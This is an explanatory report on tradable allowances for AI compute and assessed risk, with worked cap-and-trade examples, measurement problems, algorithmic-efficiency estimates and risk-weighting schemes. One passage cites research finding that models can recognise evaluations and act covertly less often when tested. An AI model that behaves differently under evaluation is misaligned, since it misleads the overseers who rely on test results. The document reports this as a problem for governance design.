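# Tradable compute and risk allowances for AI, and the alternatives to them

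## How allowance trading works and what it could limit in AI

A tradable allowance scheme caps the total amount of a harmful or risky activity and lets firms settle among themselves who carries it out. The regulator divides the total into allowances, each a right to one unit of the activity, which firms can buy and sell. Governments have used such schemes, known as cap-and-trade, for more than thirty years, mostly against air pollution. In AI, the activity would most likely be the use of compute, which is the work that specialised chips do in training and running AI systems. Engineers measure compute in single operations (FLOP) or in hours of use of a reference chip. Several writers have proposed limits on it, for reasons that range from electricity use to the danger that an AI system helps to cause a catastrophe.

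The economic case for any such limit starts from an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A developer that trains a larger model collects the revenue, but other people bear part of the harm if somebody misuses the model or if a power station burns more gas to run it. The developer therefore uses more compute than it would if it had to pay for all the harm. A regulator can respond by charging for each unit or, as in cap-and-trade, by limiting the number of units and letting trading set the price.

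*Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) traces allowance trading to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. Thomas Crocker and J. H. Dales turned Coase's idea into a plan for controlling pollution later that decade, and in 1972 David Montgomery showed formally that trading can achieve the cheapest distribution of cuts. The best-studied case is the American market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress created the market in 1990, and it covered mostly power plants. It cut emissions to about half their 1980 level, faster and more cheaply than expected. Weisbach finds that regulators rarely use trading outside environmental and natural resources law, so an AI scheme would have few close precedents.

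### The cycle

The regulator first decides which activity counts and in what unit. It then sets the cap, the number of allowances that will exist for the period (usually a year), and issues them, either at auction or free of charge. During the period, firms trade allowances and somebody measures how many units each firm uses. At the end, each firm hands in one allowance for every unit it used. The regulator cancels these and fines any firm that hands in too few. The fine has to be well above the allowance price, or firms will pay it instead of buying allowances.

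It's easy to have trading without a cap. Under American fuel-economy rules, a carmaker whose fleet beats the required miles per gallon can sell its surplus to one whose fleet falls short, but total fuel use still rises if people buy more cars and drive them further. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) make the same point about pollution credits in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, because every new firm that beats the baseline earns new credits, so emissions can grow with the industry. A programme that gave AI developers saleable credits for beating a safety or efficiency standard would have the same weakness.

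### Two developers under one cap

Suppose that developers A and B each want to use 100 units of compute next year. The regulator sets a cap of 140 and gives each of them 70 allowances, so together they must cut 60 units. Cutting compute is costly because a developer loses sales, delays a model, or pays engineers to get the same result from fewer operations. Developers make the easiest cuts first, so each further unit costs more than the last. Say that cutting q units costs q²/2 for A and 3q²/2 for B. The marginal cost of reduction, the cost of cutting one more unit, is then q for A and 3q for B.

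Without trade, each developer cuts 30 units, which costs A 450 and B 1,350, for a total of 1,800. One more unit would cost A about 30, while B's last unit cost it about 90. If A cuts the extra unit and sells the spare allowance to B at a price between those two amounts, both gain and total use stays at 140. They can keep gaining from such trades until their marginal costs are equal, which happens when A's cut is three times B's. Since the cuts must add up to 60, A cuts 45 and B cuts 15. Both marginal costs are then 45, which is also the price of an allowance.

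| | Use, equal cuts | Cost, equal cuts | Use, with trade | Cost of cutting, with trade | Allowances traded | Cost after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 450 | 55 | 1,012.5 | sells 15 for 675 | 337.5 |
| B | 70 | 1,350 | 85 | 337.5 | buys 15 for 675 | 1,012.5 |
| Both | 140 | 1,800 | 140 | 1,350 | | 1,350 |

Trade has saved 450 without changing total use. Compared with equal cuts, A is better off by 112.5 and B by 337.5. The regulator didn't need to know either firm's costs. If it had known them, it could have ordered cuts of 45 and 15 directly, but Weisbach points out that the people who run the plants tend to be the ones with this knowledge. The gain also depends on the firms having different costs. If A and B had the same costs, equal cuts would already have been the cheapest option and the firms would have had nothing to trade.

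The price of 45 is the cost of cutting the last unit. A cap of 140 strikes the right balance only if marginal harm, the expected damage from one more unit of use, is also about 45 at that level. Trading can't show whether it is, because the price carries no information about marginal harm.

The most fragile assumption in the arithmetic above is that harm depends only on the total. After trade, B runs 85 units instead of 70. If a developer can build something dangerous with 80 units that nobody can build with 70, trade has produced a danger that equal cuts would have avoided. Weisbach gives the example of a poison that is safe up to 50 units in one place. Two plants that emit 50 each do no damage, but if they trade until one emits 75, whatever lives near that plant dies. Environmental lawyers call these concentrations hot spots. Carbon dioxide doesn't cause them, because it mixes evenly through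 the atmosphere and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Compute is more like carbon for harms that add up across developers, such as electricity use, and more like the poison for harms that don't, such as the chance that one very large model acquires a dangerous skill.

The example also assumes that the regulator can measure use. If A reports 55 units but runs 75, real use is 160 while the register shows 140. Every kind of regulation needs measurement, but trading changes what the inspector has to observe. Enforcing a rule that demands a particular safeguard means checking that the firm has installed it, whereas an allowance scheme needs a count of each firm's use that is accurate enough to base payments on.

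Finally, the example assumes that neither firm controls the price, as in a market with many firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Suppose A can name its price and B can only choose how many allowances to buy. A then does best by selling between eight and nine allowances instead of 15, at about 64 each. Total use is still 140, so the cap still holds, but the cost of meeting it rises from 1,350 to about 1,433, and most of the benefit of trade goes to A. A dominant developer might go further and hoard allowances to keep a rival small. In deep markets, outsiders can also take allowances out of use. Environmental groups, for example, have bought pollution permits simply to retire them.

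### What a cap on AI could cover

Proposals differ a good deal over what to limit. The main candidates are these:

- Training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the total compute available for high-stakes runs in a given period, with permits that go further for developers with stronger safeguards.
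- Research compute, which includes training but also the experiments, data generation and internal use of AI that go into making better models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a cap of 10% of a company's compute as an example. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a fall from 66% to 20%.
- Compute for serving users, also known as inference: the work of answering customers' requests once a model exists. This is the part that Bornstein and Bedi would cap.
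- Chips, either the stock that a country or company holds or the number that factories may add each year. Permits for new chips and robots form part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for delaying superintelligence.
- Assessed risk, meaning an evaluator's estimate of the expected harm from a model or activity. This comes closest to what a regulator cares about, and it is much the hardest of the five to count.

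The limits on research compute in this list are shares of a company's total compute, whereas the cap in the worked example is a fixed quantity. A company that cut research from 66% of its compute to 20% would be using as much compute for research as before once its total compute reached 3.3 times its original level. To issue tradable allowances under a fixed cap, a regulator would have to convert the share into a number of chip-hours. It could instead let companies that stay below the percentage sell credits to those that exceed it, as carmakers do with fuel economy, but then it couldn't be certain how much compute would go to research in total.

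The choice of which quantity to limit depends on the aim, and the proposals have competing aims. Lifland wants to delay when AI systems reach any given level of capability, which he calls pacing. The AI Futures Project, on whose blog he writes, presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a similar recommendation. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Christoph is more concerned with the risk of each large run. He wants developers with weak safeguards to pay more for the same compute, so that spending on safety saves them money. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller firms and universities compete with the largest companies.

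People with these different aims can agree on capping compute and still want nearly incompatible laws. Dean and Larsen would limit compute for research but let companies go on serving customers, which takes up 51% of compute in their example of a slowed-down company. Bornstein and Bedi would limit compute for serving customers and leave training alone, because they think a blanket cap would damage leading research. A method that gets the same answer from half the operations is what an energy-saving scheme is meant to encourage, but it is a way around a cap meant to slow AI down. Lifland worries in particular about limits that delay training runs but leave software research untouched, because better methods would pile up unused and progress could then come in a burst when a regulator finally approved the runs.

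Any scheme that covers more than one activity or danger must also settle whether they all share one cap. With a single allowance, the regulator converts everything into one unit at fixed exchange rates, and a developer can cut wherever cutting is cheapest. With several baskets, each group of risks has its own cap, and allowances from one basket can't cover use in another, or can do so only within limits. In the two-developer example, suppose that A's compute goes into systems that could help with biological weapons and B's into systems that could help with cyberattacks. One cap of 140 costs 1,350 to meet and leaves 85 units of cyber-relevant work. Two baskets of 70 cost 1,800 and hold each kind of work to 70. Whether the separate limits are worth the extra 450 depends on how harm rises within each basket and how reliable the exchange rate between them is.

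### Compute futures and the legal position

In 2026 "tradable compute" usually meant futures on the price of renting AI chips, which financial firms were preparing. A future is a contract that fixes a price for a later date. A developer that expects to rent a million chip-hours next spring might buy futures at $3 an hour. If the rental price rises to $4, the developer pays an extra $1 million for its chips and receives $1 million from the contract. A chip owner who fears falling rents might sell these futures, and so might a speculator who owns no chips. Unlike allowances, futures don't limit computing, because the parties can write any number of contracts and none of them gives anyone permission to compute.

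The exchanges were slower to launch compute futures than they had hoped. CME Group, the American derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on rental prices for two Nvidia chips from 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). It needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, and The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that approval would not arrive in time. CME's head complained that a prediction market, Kalshi, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its request for input (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Elsewhere, a company called Architect offers compute futures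 from an exchange in Bermuda, and on 3 December Compute Desk (2026), which publishes chip-rental indexes, announced cash-settled futures on a venue under Cypriot supervision. It describes them as the first on any EU-regulated venue.

Compute futures markets would probably increase the quantity of compute, if they affect it at all. The Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes lenders who struggle to price risk and smaller operators who pay double-digit interest as a result. An operator that can lock in its rental income should be able to borrow more cheaply and build more. The article also raises a problem that an allowance scheme would share. Chips, servers, locations and rental periods all differ, so both a futures exchange and a regulator would need a standard unit of compute before anyone could trade. Under a cap, a developer would face two prices,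 the rent for the chips and the price of the allowances to use them, and futures could help it hedge either.

As of 4 December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a tradable allowance scheme for AI. This is most certain for governments' own programmes and draft rules; a legislator somewhere may have introduced a bill that attracted little notice. The closest official measures are American controls on chip exports. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes Biden administration rules that limited how many chips a middle tier of countries could import without specific licences. The Trump administration scrapped them. A draft replacement in early 2026 again sorted orders by quantity. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported that buyers of 200,000 chips or more might have to invest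 in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department soon withdrew that draft too, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Both were licensing systems, and neither's reported terms included a right to sell unused quota.

The American debate at the end of 2026 concerns a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which safety duties apply. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He argued that a threshold roughly 100 times below the compute of leading models would burden smaller developers and favour the best-funded laboratories. A threshold does not limit total compute, because any number of developers may exceed it as often as they like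 if they accept the safety duties.

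## What one allowance should measure

The example of developers A and B used a "unit of compute" without defining it. A real scheme has to define an allowance as a number of operations, the use of a chip over some period, or an amount of assessed risk. Ideally the unit would be easy for the regulator to measure, closely tied to harm, and hard for developers to game. Chip use is the easiest to measure and assessed risk is the most closely tied to harm, with operations somewhere in between.

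### Chips and operations

Compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace this to four properties:

- Detectability: large training runs need thousands of chips, in data centres that draw a great deal of power and often show up in satellite images.
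- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- A concentrated supply chain: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

All four are mainly properties of hardware. The regulator may want to know how much computing a developer actually did, but a chip count shows only the developer's capacity, and locating a data centre doesn't reveal how much of it was used. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring the compute used for a particular model are not yet fully standardised.

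Chip-hours can be converted to operations using the chip's speed and the share of that speed a training run achieves. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a run achieves 40% of that speed. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. If engineers raise the 40% to 50%, the same chip-hours yield 25% more operations. A cap on operations would account for that gain, unlike a cap on chip-hours, but only if the regulator can trust the developer's logs.

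Chips also improve. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. The average chip had become about 21% more powerful in three months. A cap on the number of chips would let computing power grow at that pace, so an allowance has to be measured in units of a standard chip, such as the Nvidia H100 that Epoch AI uses for its conversions. Any conversion formula leaves something out, though. If it counts only speed, developers will buy chips with better memory and faster connections.

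Operations need a similar conversion. AI training increasingly uses low-precision arithmetic, which represents each number with fewer bits so that a chip can do more operations per second. The rules would have to set how many low-precision operations equal one standard operation, or developers would choose whichever kind of arithmetic the rules undercount.

### Why equal compute can carry unequal risk

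Compute is a decent guide to what the largest models can do, but a much worse one for other models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th.

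So a compute cap suits dangers that only the very largest models pose. It is less suited to dangers that a small, efficient model could also pose. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models trained with little compute may have dangerous capabilities. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure danger, and a high score is at best a sign that a model might also be good at something harmful.

The models in that comparison all came out by March 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, does not fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it probably took less training compute than its predecessor, yet it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then post-train it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led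 to success. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million and $2 million. A cap on final training runs would therefore count almost 90% less compute for an equally capable model.

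OpenAI's total use of compute did not fall. Epoch AI puts its spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a cap on final runs would also miss. Lifland, and Dean and Larsen, describe caps on all research compute, which would include experiments. The dip in final-run compute may also be temporary. Epoch AI expected compute for reinforcement learning to grow until it made up a large part of the total, after which developers would have to scale up their runs again.

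Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, makes it harder to decide whose compute an allowance should count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. The savings have limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

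Under a cap, one developer could hand in allowances for training a large model, and a dozen others could then train small models on its answers while handing in allowances only for their own runs. If the regulator also required each of them to cover the large run, it would count the same operations again for each developer. It could instead divide the allowances required for the large run among them, but it would need to know who had used the answers.

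Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A cap on training doesn't cover this, and a cap on serving users may miss the most worrying cases. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a cap would have to reach very small clusters to keep it from running. The paper adds that if a model becomes dangerous only when it computes for a very long time, only large, easily monitored clusters may be able to run it that way.

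### How a fixed cap loosens

The biggest weakness of compute as a unit is that each operation accomplishes more every year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, C operations t years from now will do what C × gᵗ operations would do today. After two years, a fixed cap would permit 9 times as much effective compute if g is 3, and 36 times as much if g is 6.

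A fixed cap on operations would still slow the growth of effective compute a lot. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes that growth to better hardware (1.5x a year), more spending on hardware (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x), which multiply to about 11x a year. Under the cap, only better algorithms would add to effective compute, so after two years it would be 9 times its starting level instead of about 127 times.

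To hold effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the cap every year by g, the factor by which algorithms improve. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the cap of 140 units that A and B shared would have to fall to 47 after one year and 16 after two. At 6x a year, it would have to fall to 23 and then 4.

Nobody knows g precisely. The best-known figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training fell about 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale of capability and estimated 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was 10x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20x. It was published by the Machine Intelligence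 Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Effective compute after two years of a constant cap | Yearly cut that holds effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 estimate | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 9x | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x–50x | 36x | 83% |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x–50x | 100x | 90% |
| MIRI | 20x | 2x–200x | 400x | 95% |

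Ho led or wrote the work behind the first three rows, so they aren't independent. The estimates also haven't all moved upward. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a rate of 3.22x a year (interval 1.54x to 6.75x), estimated from the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Part of the spread comes from sparse data. One common method picks a level of capability and tracks the smallest amount of compute that has reached it so far, so the trend line often rests on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but they show how easily a single model can distort the estimate.

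The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Distillation and new post-training methods both speed this up. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pre-training. A regulator that wants to keep a known dangerous capability from spreading should care most about the catch-up rate, while one that wants to slow the leading developers needs the rate at the frontier, where there is no better model to distil.

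Errors in the assumed rate compound each year. If the regulator cuts the cap assuming 3x a year and the true rate is 10x, then after two years developers have about 11 times the effective compute it intended. If it assumes 10x and the true rate is 3x, they have 9% of what it intended.

Algorithms may improve more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶, by Epoch AI's reading of the results. The paper attributes 88% of the gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefit grows with scale in this way. Most of the progress may therefore have come from a couple of old ideas that helped more as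 runs got bigger, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

Setting a cap on that basis would be risky. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the calculation extrapolates to 10²³. They also left out post-training. As Epoch AI points out, models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A fixed cap would probably loosen more slowly than the historical rates imply, but nobody can say by how much.

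Even a regulator that knew g would struggle to keep up with it. Emissions caps usually tighten by a few per cent a year, while this cap would have to tighten by two-thirds or more. Annual steps would also be too coarse, because at 6x a year an operation in December does nearly six times the work of one in January. Developers would therefore put off their largest runs until the end of each period.

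A shrinking cap must also cover ever smaller users. If a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips today and algorithms improve 10x a year, it will take 100 chips in two years. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if this continues, for example when a single consumer chip is enough. He concludes that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research on algorithms as well. That would be far more intrusive than a cap on compute, and allowances would not make it easier.

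### Slices of a total risk

An allowance for risk avoids this problem in principle, because a model's assessed risk should rise when better algorithms make it more dangerous. Suppose a government will accept a one-in-1,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, a term the law would have to define. It could divide that chance into 1,000 allowances of one in a million each. A developer whose model has an assessed risk of 50 in a million would hand in 50 allowances.

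*Risk Contracts*, an early forum post on the idea that seems to date from 2016, proposes that people trade the right to endanger the world much as firms trade the right to emit carbon dioxide. Each person might start with a budget of a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of destroying the world, or roughly seven in a million for everyone alive at the time, and would subtract the risk of each action from it. Anyone who sold part of their budget would first have to deduct the chance that the buyer breaks the rules, and anyone who built an AI system would have to give it a budget out of their own.

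Simple subtraction is inaccurate when the risks are large. One commenter gave the example of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver that the player spins before every pull. Seven pulls use up 7/6 of a budget of 1, but the chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72%. In general, if developers have independent risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… For ten developers at 1% each, this gives 9.6% instead of 10%, and at one in a million each the difference is negligible. For larger risks, the regulator could require −ln(1 − p) allowances instead of p, because those amounts add up exactly.

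Correlation is harder to deal with. Suppose A and B each have a 1% risk, only because both rely on the same safety method, which either works for both or fails for both. Their combined risk is 1%. If B shuts down and sells its allowances to C, whose 1% risk is independent of A's, the combined risk rises to almost 2% although the number of allowances hasn't changed. The cap of 2% still holds, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Adding up the risks is therefore a cautious rule as long as each catastrophe has a single source. It can understate the danger when systems combine. For example, one developer's model might find a security flaw that another's exploits, and a separate assessment of each model might find little wrong with either.

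All of this assumes that somebody can work out p. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated proposal for a tradable cap on risk from AI, concedes that sensors can measure emissions, whereas estimating risk requires scenarios and expert judgement. It also asks whether the developer, the company that deploys an AI system or the user should be responsible for the system's risk.

AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe a risk cap is meant to prevent, so assessors can't work from past frequencies. They have to break the danger into steps, such as whether the model has the skill, whether someone tries to misuse it and whether the safeguards fail. They then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. Two assessors who differ by only a factor of two at each of five steps can end up 32 times apart, so one might require 10 allowances for a model and the other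 320.

*Risk Contracts* answers similar doubts by arguing that upper bounds are enough. Rocket engineers, for instance, calculate how likely components are to fail and add backups until the risk is low enough. That works for parts they can test many times. A critic cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models showed little risk, and argued that people who manage risk with a model take less of the risk it covers and more of the risk it doesn't.

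Trading would make this worse, because it steers activity towards projects whose risks assessors have underestimated, so overestimates elsewhere don't cancel out the error. Suppose every project carries a risk of 10 in a million, but assessors rate half of them at 1 and the other half at 100. Under a cap of 100 in a million, developers could run 100 of the projects rated at 1 or just one of those rated at 100. If they run the 100, the real risk is about 1,000 in a million, ten times the cap.

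Much of the assessment would rest on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and how long it can compute, and that these conditions often differ from those in real use. A developer that pays for each unit of assessed risk has an incentive to prefer tests that reveal less of what its model can do.

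Models can sometimes also tell that they are in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly when they were aware of a test. A good result could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it recognised the test. Mistaking recognition for safety lets one dangerous model through under an ordinary safety rule, but under a tradable cap it also leaves the developer with spare allowances to sell to someone who wants to take more risk. A more modest use of evaluations would keep compute as the unit and let the results change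 how many allowances a run needs.

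## One allowance for all AI risks

Under a single allowance, the regulator must give each risk a weight before evaluation results can change how many allowances a run needs. If biological risk has a weight of 3 and cyber risk a weight of 1, a developer hands in three allowances for each unit of biological risk and one for each unit of cyber risk.

### When the weights give the cheapest cuts

Write eᵢⱼ for the amount of risk j that developer i causes, wⱼ for the weight of that risk and K for the cap. The scheme then requires that

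Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ ≤ K.

If an allowance sells for p, each unit of risk j costs a developer p × wⱼ, even if the developer got its allowances free, because it could have sold them. The developer therefore keeps cutting risk j until its marginal cost of reduction equals p × wⱼ. Every developer faces the same price and weights, so they all end up with the same marginal cost of reducing a given risk.

This doesn't yet minimize the cost of the total reduction in harm. Marginal harm, hⱼ, is the damage done by one more unit of risk j. The last dollar that developers spend on cutting risk j avoids hⱼ/(p × wⱼ) units of harm. If that figure is higher for biological risk than for cyber risk, moving a dollar from cyber to biological safeguards would avoid more harm at no extra cost. These gains end only when hⱼ/wⱼ is the same for every risk, so the weights must be proportional to marginal harm. Only the ratio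 between the weights matters, since weights of 6 and 2 with twice as many allowances have the same effect as weights of 3 and 1.

A wrong ratio between the weights raises the cost of avoiding a given amount of harm. Suppose that, without a cap, developers would cause 100 units each of biological and cyber risk. Each unit of biological risk does 3 units of harm, and each unit of cyber risk does 1. Cutting q units of either risk costs q²/2, so the marginal cost is q. With weights of 3 and 1 and an allowance price of p, developers cut biological risk by 3p and cyber risk by p, which avoids 9p + p = 10p units of harm. Avoiding 100 units of harm therefore takes a price of 10 and cuts of 30 and 10, which cost 450 + 50 = 500. With equal weights, developers cut each risk by p and avoid only 4p units of harm, so avoiding 100 units takes cuts of 25 each and costs 625.

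That comparison assumes the regulator adjusts the cap until developers avoid 100 units of harm. But a regulator with the wrong weights may well not know that the cap needs adjusting. With the right weights, the uncontrolled activity would use 400 allowances, so a cap of 300 removes 100 units of harm. The table keeps the cyber weight at 1 and varies the biological weight. The last column shows what happens if the regulator leaves the cap at 300.

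| Biological weight | Biological cut | Cyber cut | Cost of avoiding 100 units of harm | Harm avoided if the cap stays at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 625 | 0 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 510 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 29.4 | 11.8 | 502 | 59 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| 6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 512 | 205 |

A moderately wrong weight wastes little money. A weight of 6, twice the correct weight, raises the cost of avoiding a given amount of harm by only about 2%. But a wrong weight has a much larger effect on how strict the cap is. At a weight of 2, developers need exactly 300 allowances for everything they were already doing, so the cap has no effect. At a weight of 6, they avoid twice as much harm as the regulator intended, at more than four times the cost.

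A regulator could make a milder mistake by requiring one allowance for each unit of either risk. Because the best plan cuts 40 units in total, the regulator might issue 160 allowances. Developers would then cut 20 units of each risk and avoid 80 units of harm, compared with 100 under the best plan.

When cutting two risks costs about the same, it is safer to overweight the more harmful one. Avoiding 100 units of harm would cost 556 if the regulator gave cyber risk no weight, and 5,000 if it gave biological risk no weight. All these numbers are based on the assumption that each unit of a risk does the same harm as the one before. If marginal harm rises as a risk grows, a fixed weight is correct at only one level of that risk.

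### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

The AI proposal closest to this design comes from Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, who set it out for the World Economic Forum in February 2026. His cap on compute would apply to training runs that a regulator identifies as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability. A multiplier would raise or lower the number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute, informed by independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse.

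For instance, a run of 10 million chip-hours with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 15 million permits, which cost $30 million at $2 each. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 0.8, the run needs 8 million permits, which cost $16 million, so the developer gains if those safeguards cost less than $14 million. It would also gain by spending less than $14 million to persuade the evaluators that its existing safeguards deserve the lower multiplier.

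The multiplier also means that the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. Sixty million permits cover 40 million chip-hours at a multiplier of 1.5 and 75 million at 0.8. Total risk stays the same if the safeguards have cut the risk of each chip-hour in proportion, but it rises by almost 90% if the evaluators were too generous and the risk of each chip-hour hasn't changed.

Much therefore depends on the multiplier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine when a risky activity may go ahead. If one run is 1,000 times as dangerous as another of the same size, their multipliers must also differ by a factor of 1,000. The permits would then, in effect, measure assessed risk. Christoph gives no formula for the multiplier and doesn't say how evaluators should weigh biological danger against cyber danger.

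He would enforce the scheme through random audits and escalating penalties, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Permit auctions would raise money for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them, and governments could agree to recognise one another's audits.

Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that permits would be one layer among several, alongside incident reporting and rules for particular uses of AI. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs and to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the thresholds. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring to watch private research. He replies that bank regulators already handle similar problems with risk-weighted capital, and that imperfect pricing is better than none.

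The permits for new chips and robots in *AI 2040* have no such multiplier. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes them as going to the highest bidder, so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same price.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, goes further than Christoph by dropping compute as the unit. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's access to a company, would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a set period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1% a month. The proposal doesn't include trade, but it would become a single-allowance scheme if companies could sell the unused part of their limits.

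A limit on assessed risk would reward anything that lowers risk. A company might choose an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, a choice that a compute cap would discourage. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version the best of the options it examines, but it has serious doubts about whether governments could run it well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove bias.

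Trade would add to that pressure. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 2.3%, the average is 1%, and a company with a 1% allowance has nothing to sell. If an assessor who says 0.5% replaces the one who said 2.3%, the average falls to 0.4% and the company can sell the unused 0.6 percentage points to a rival.

### Greenhouse gases under Kyoto

Climate policy has used a single set of weights for decades. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, gave each participating rich country one target for several greenhouse gases, so a country could cut methane instead of carbon dioxide. Governments converted between gases using global warming potentials. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, the UN climate convention's history of the subject, likens these to exchange rates. A gas's global warming potential is the heat that a kilogram of it traps over some period, divided by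 the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Kyoto used 100 years.

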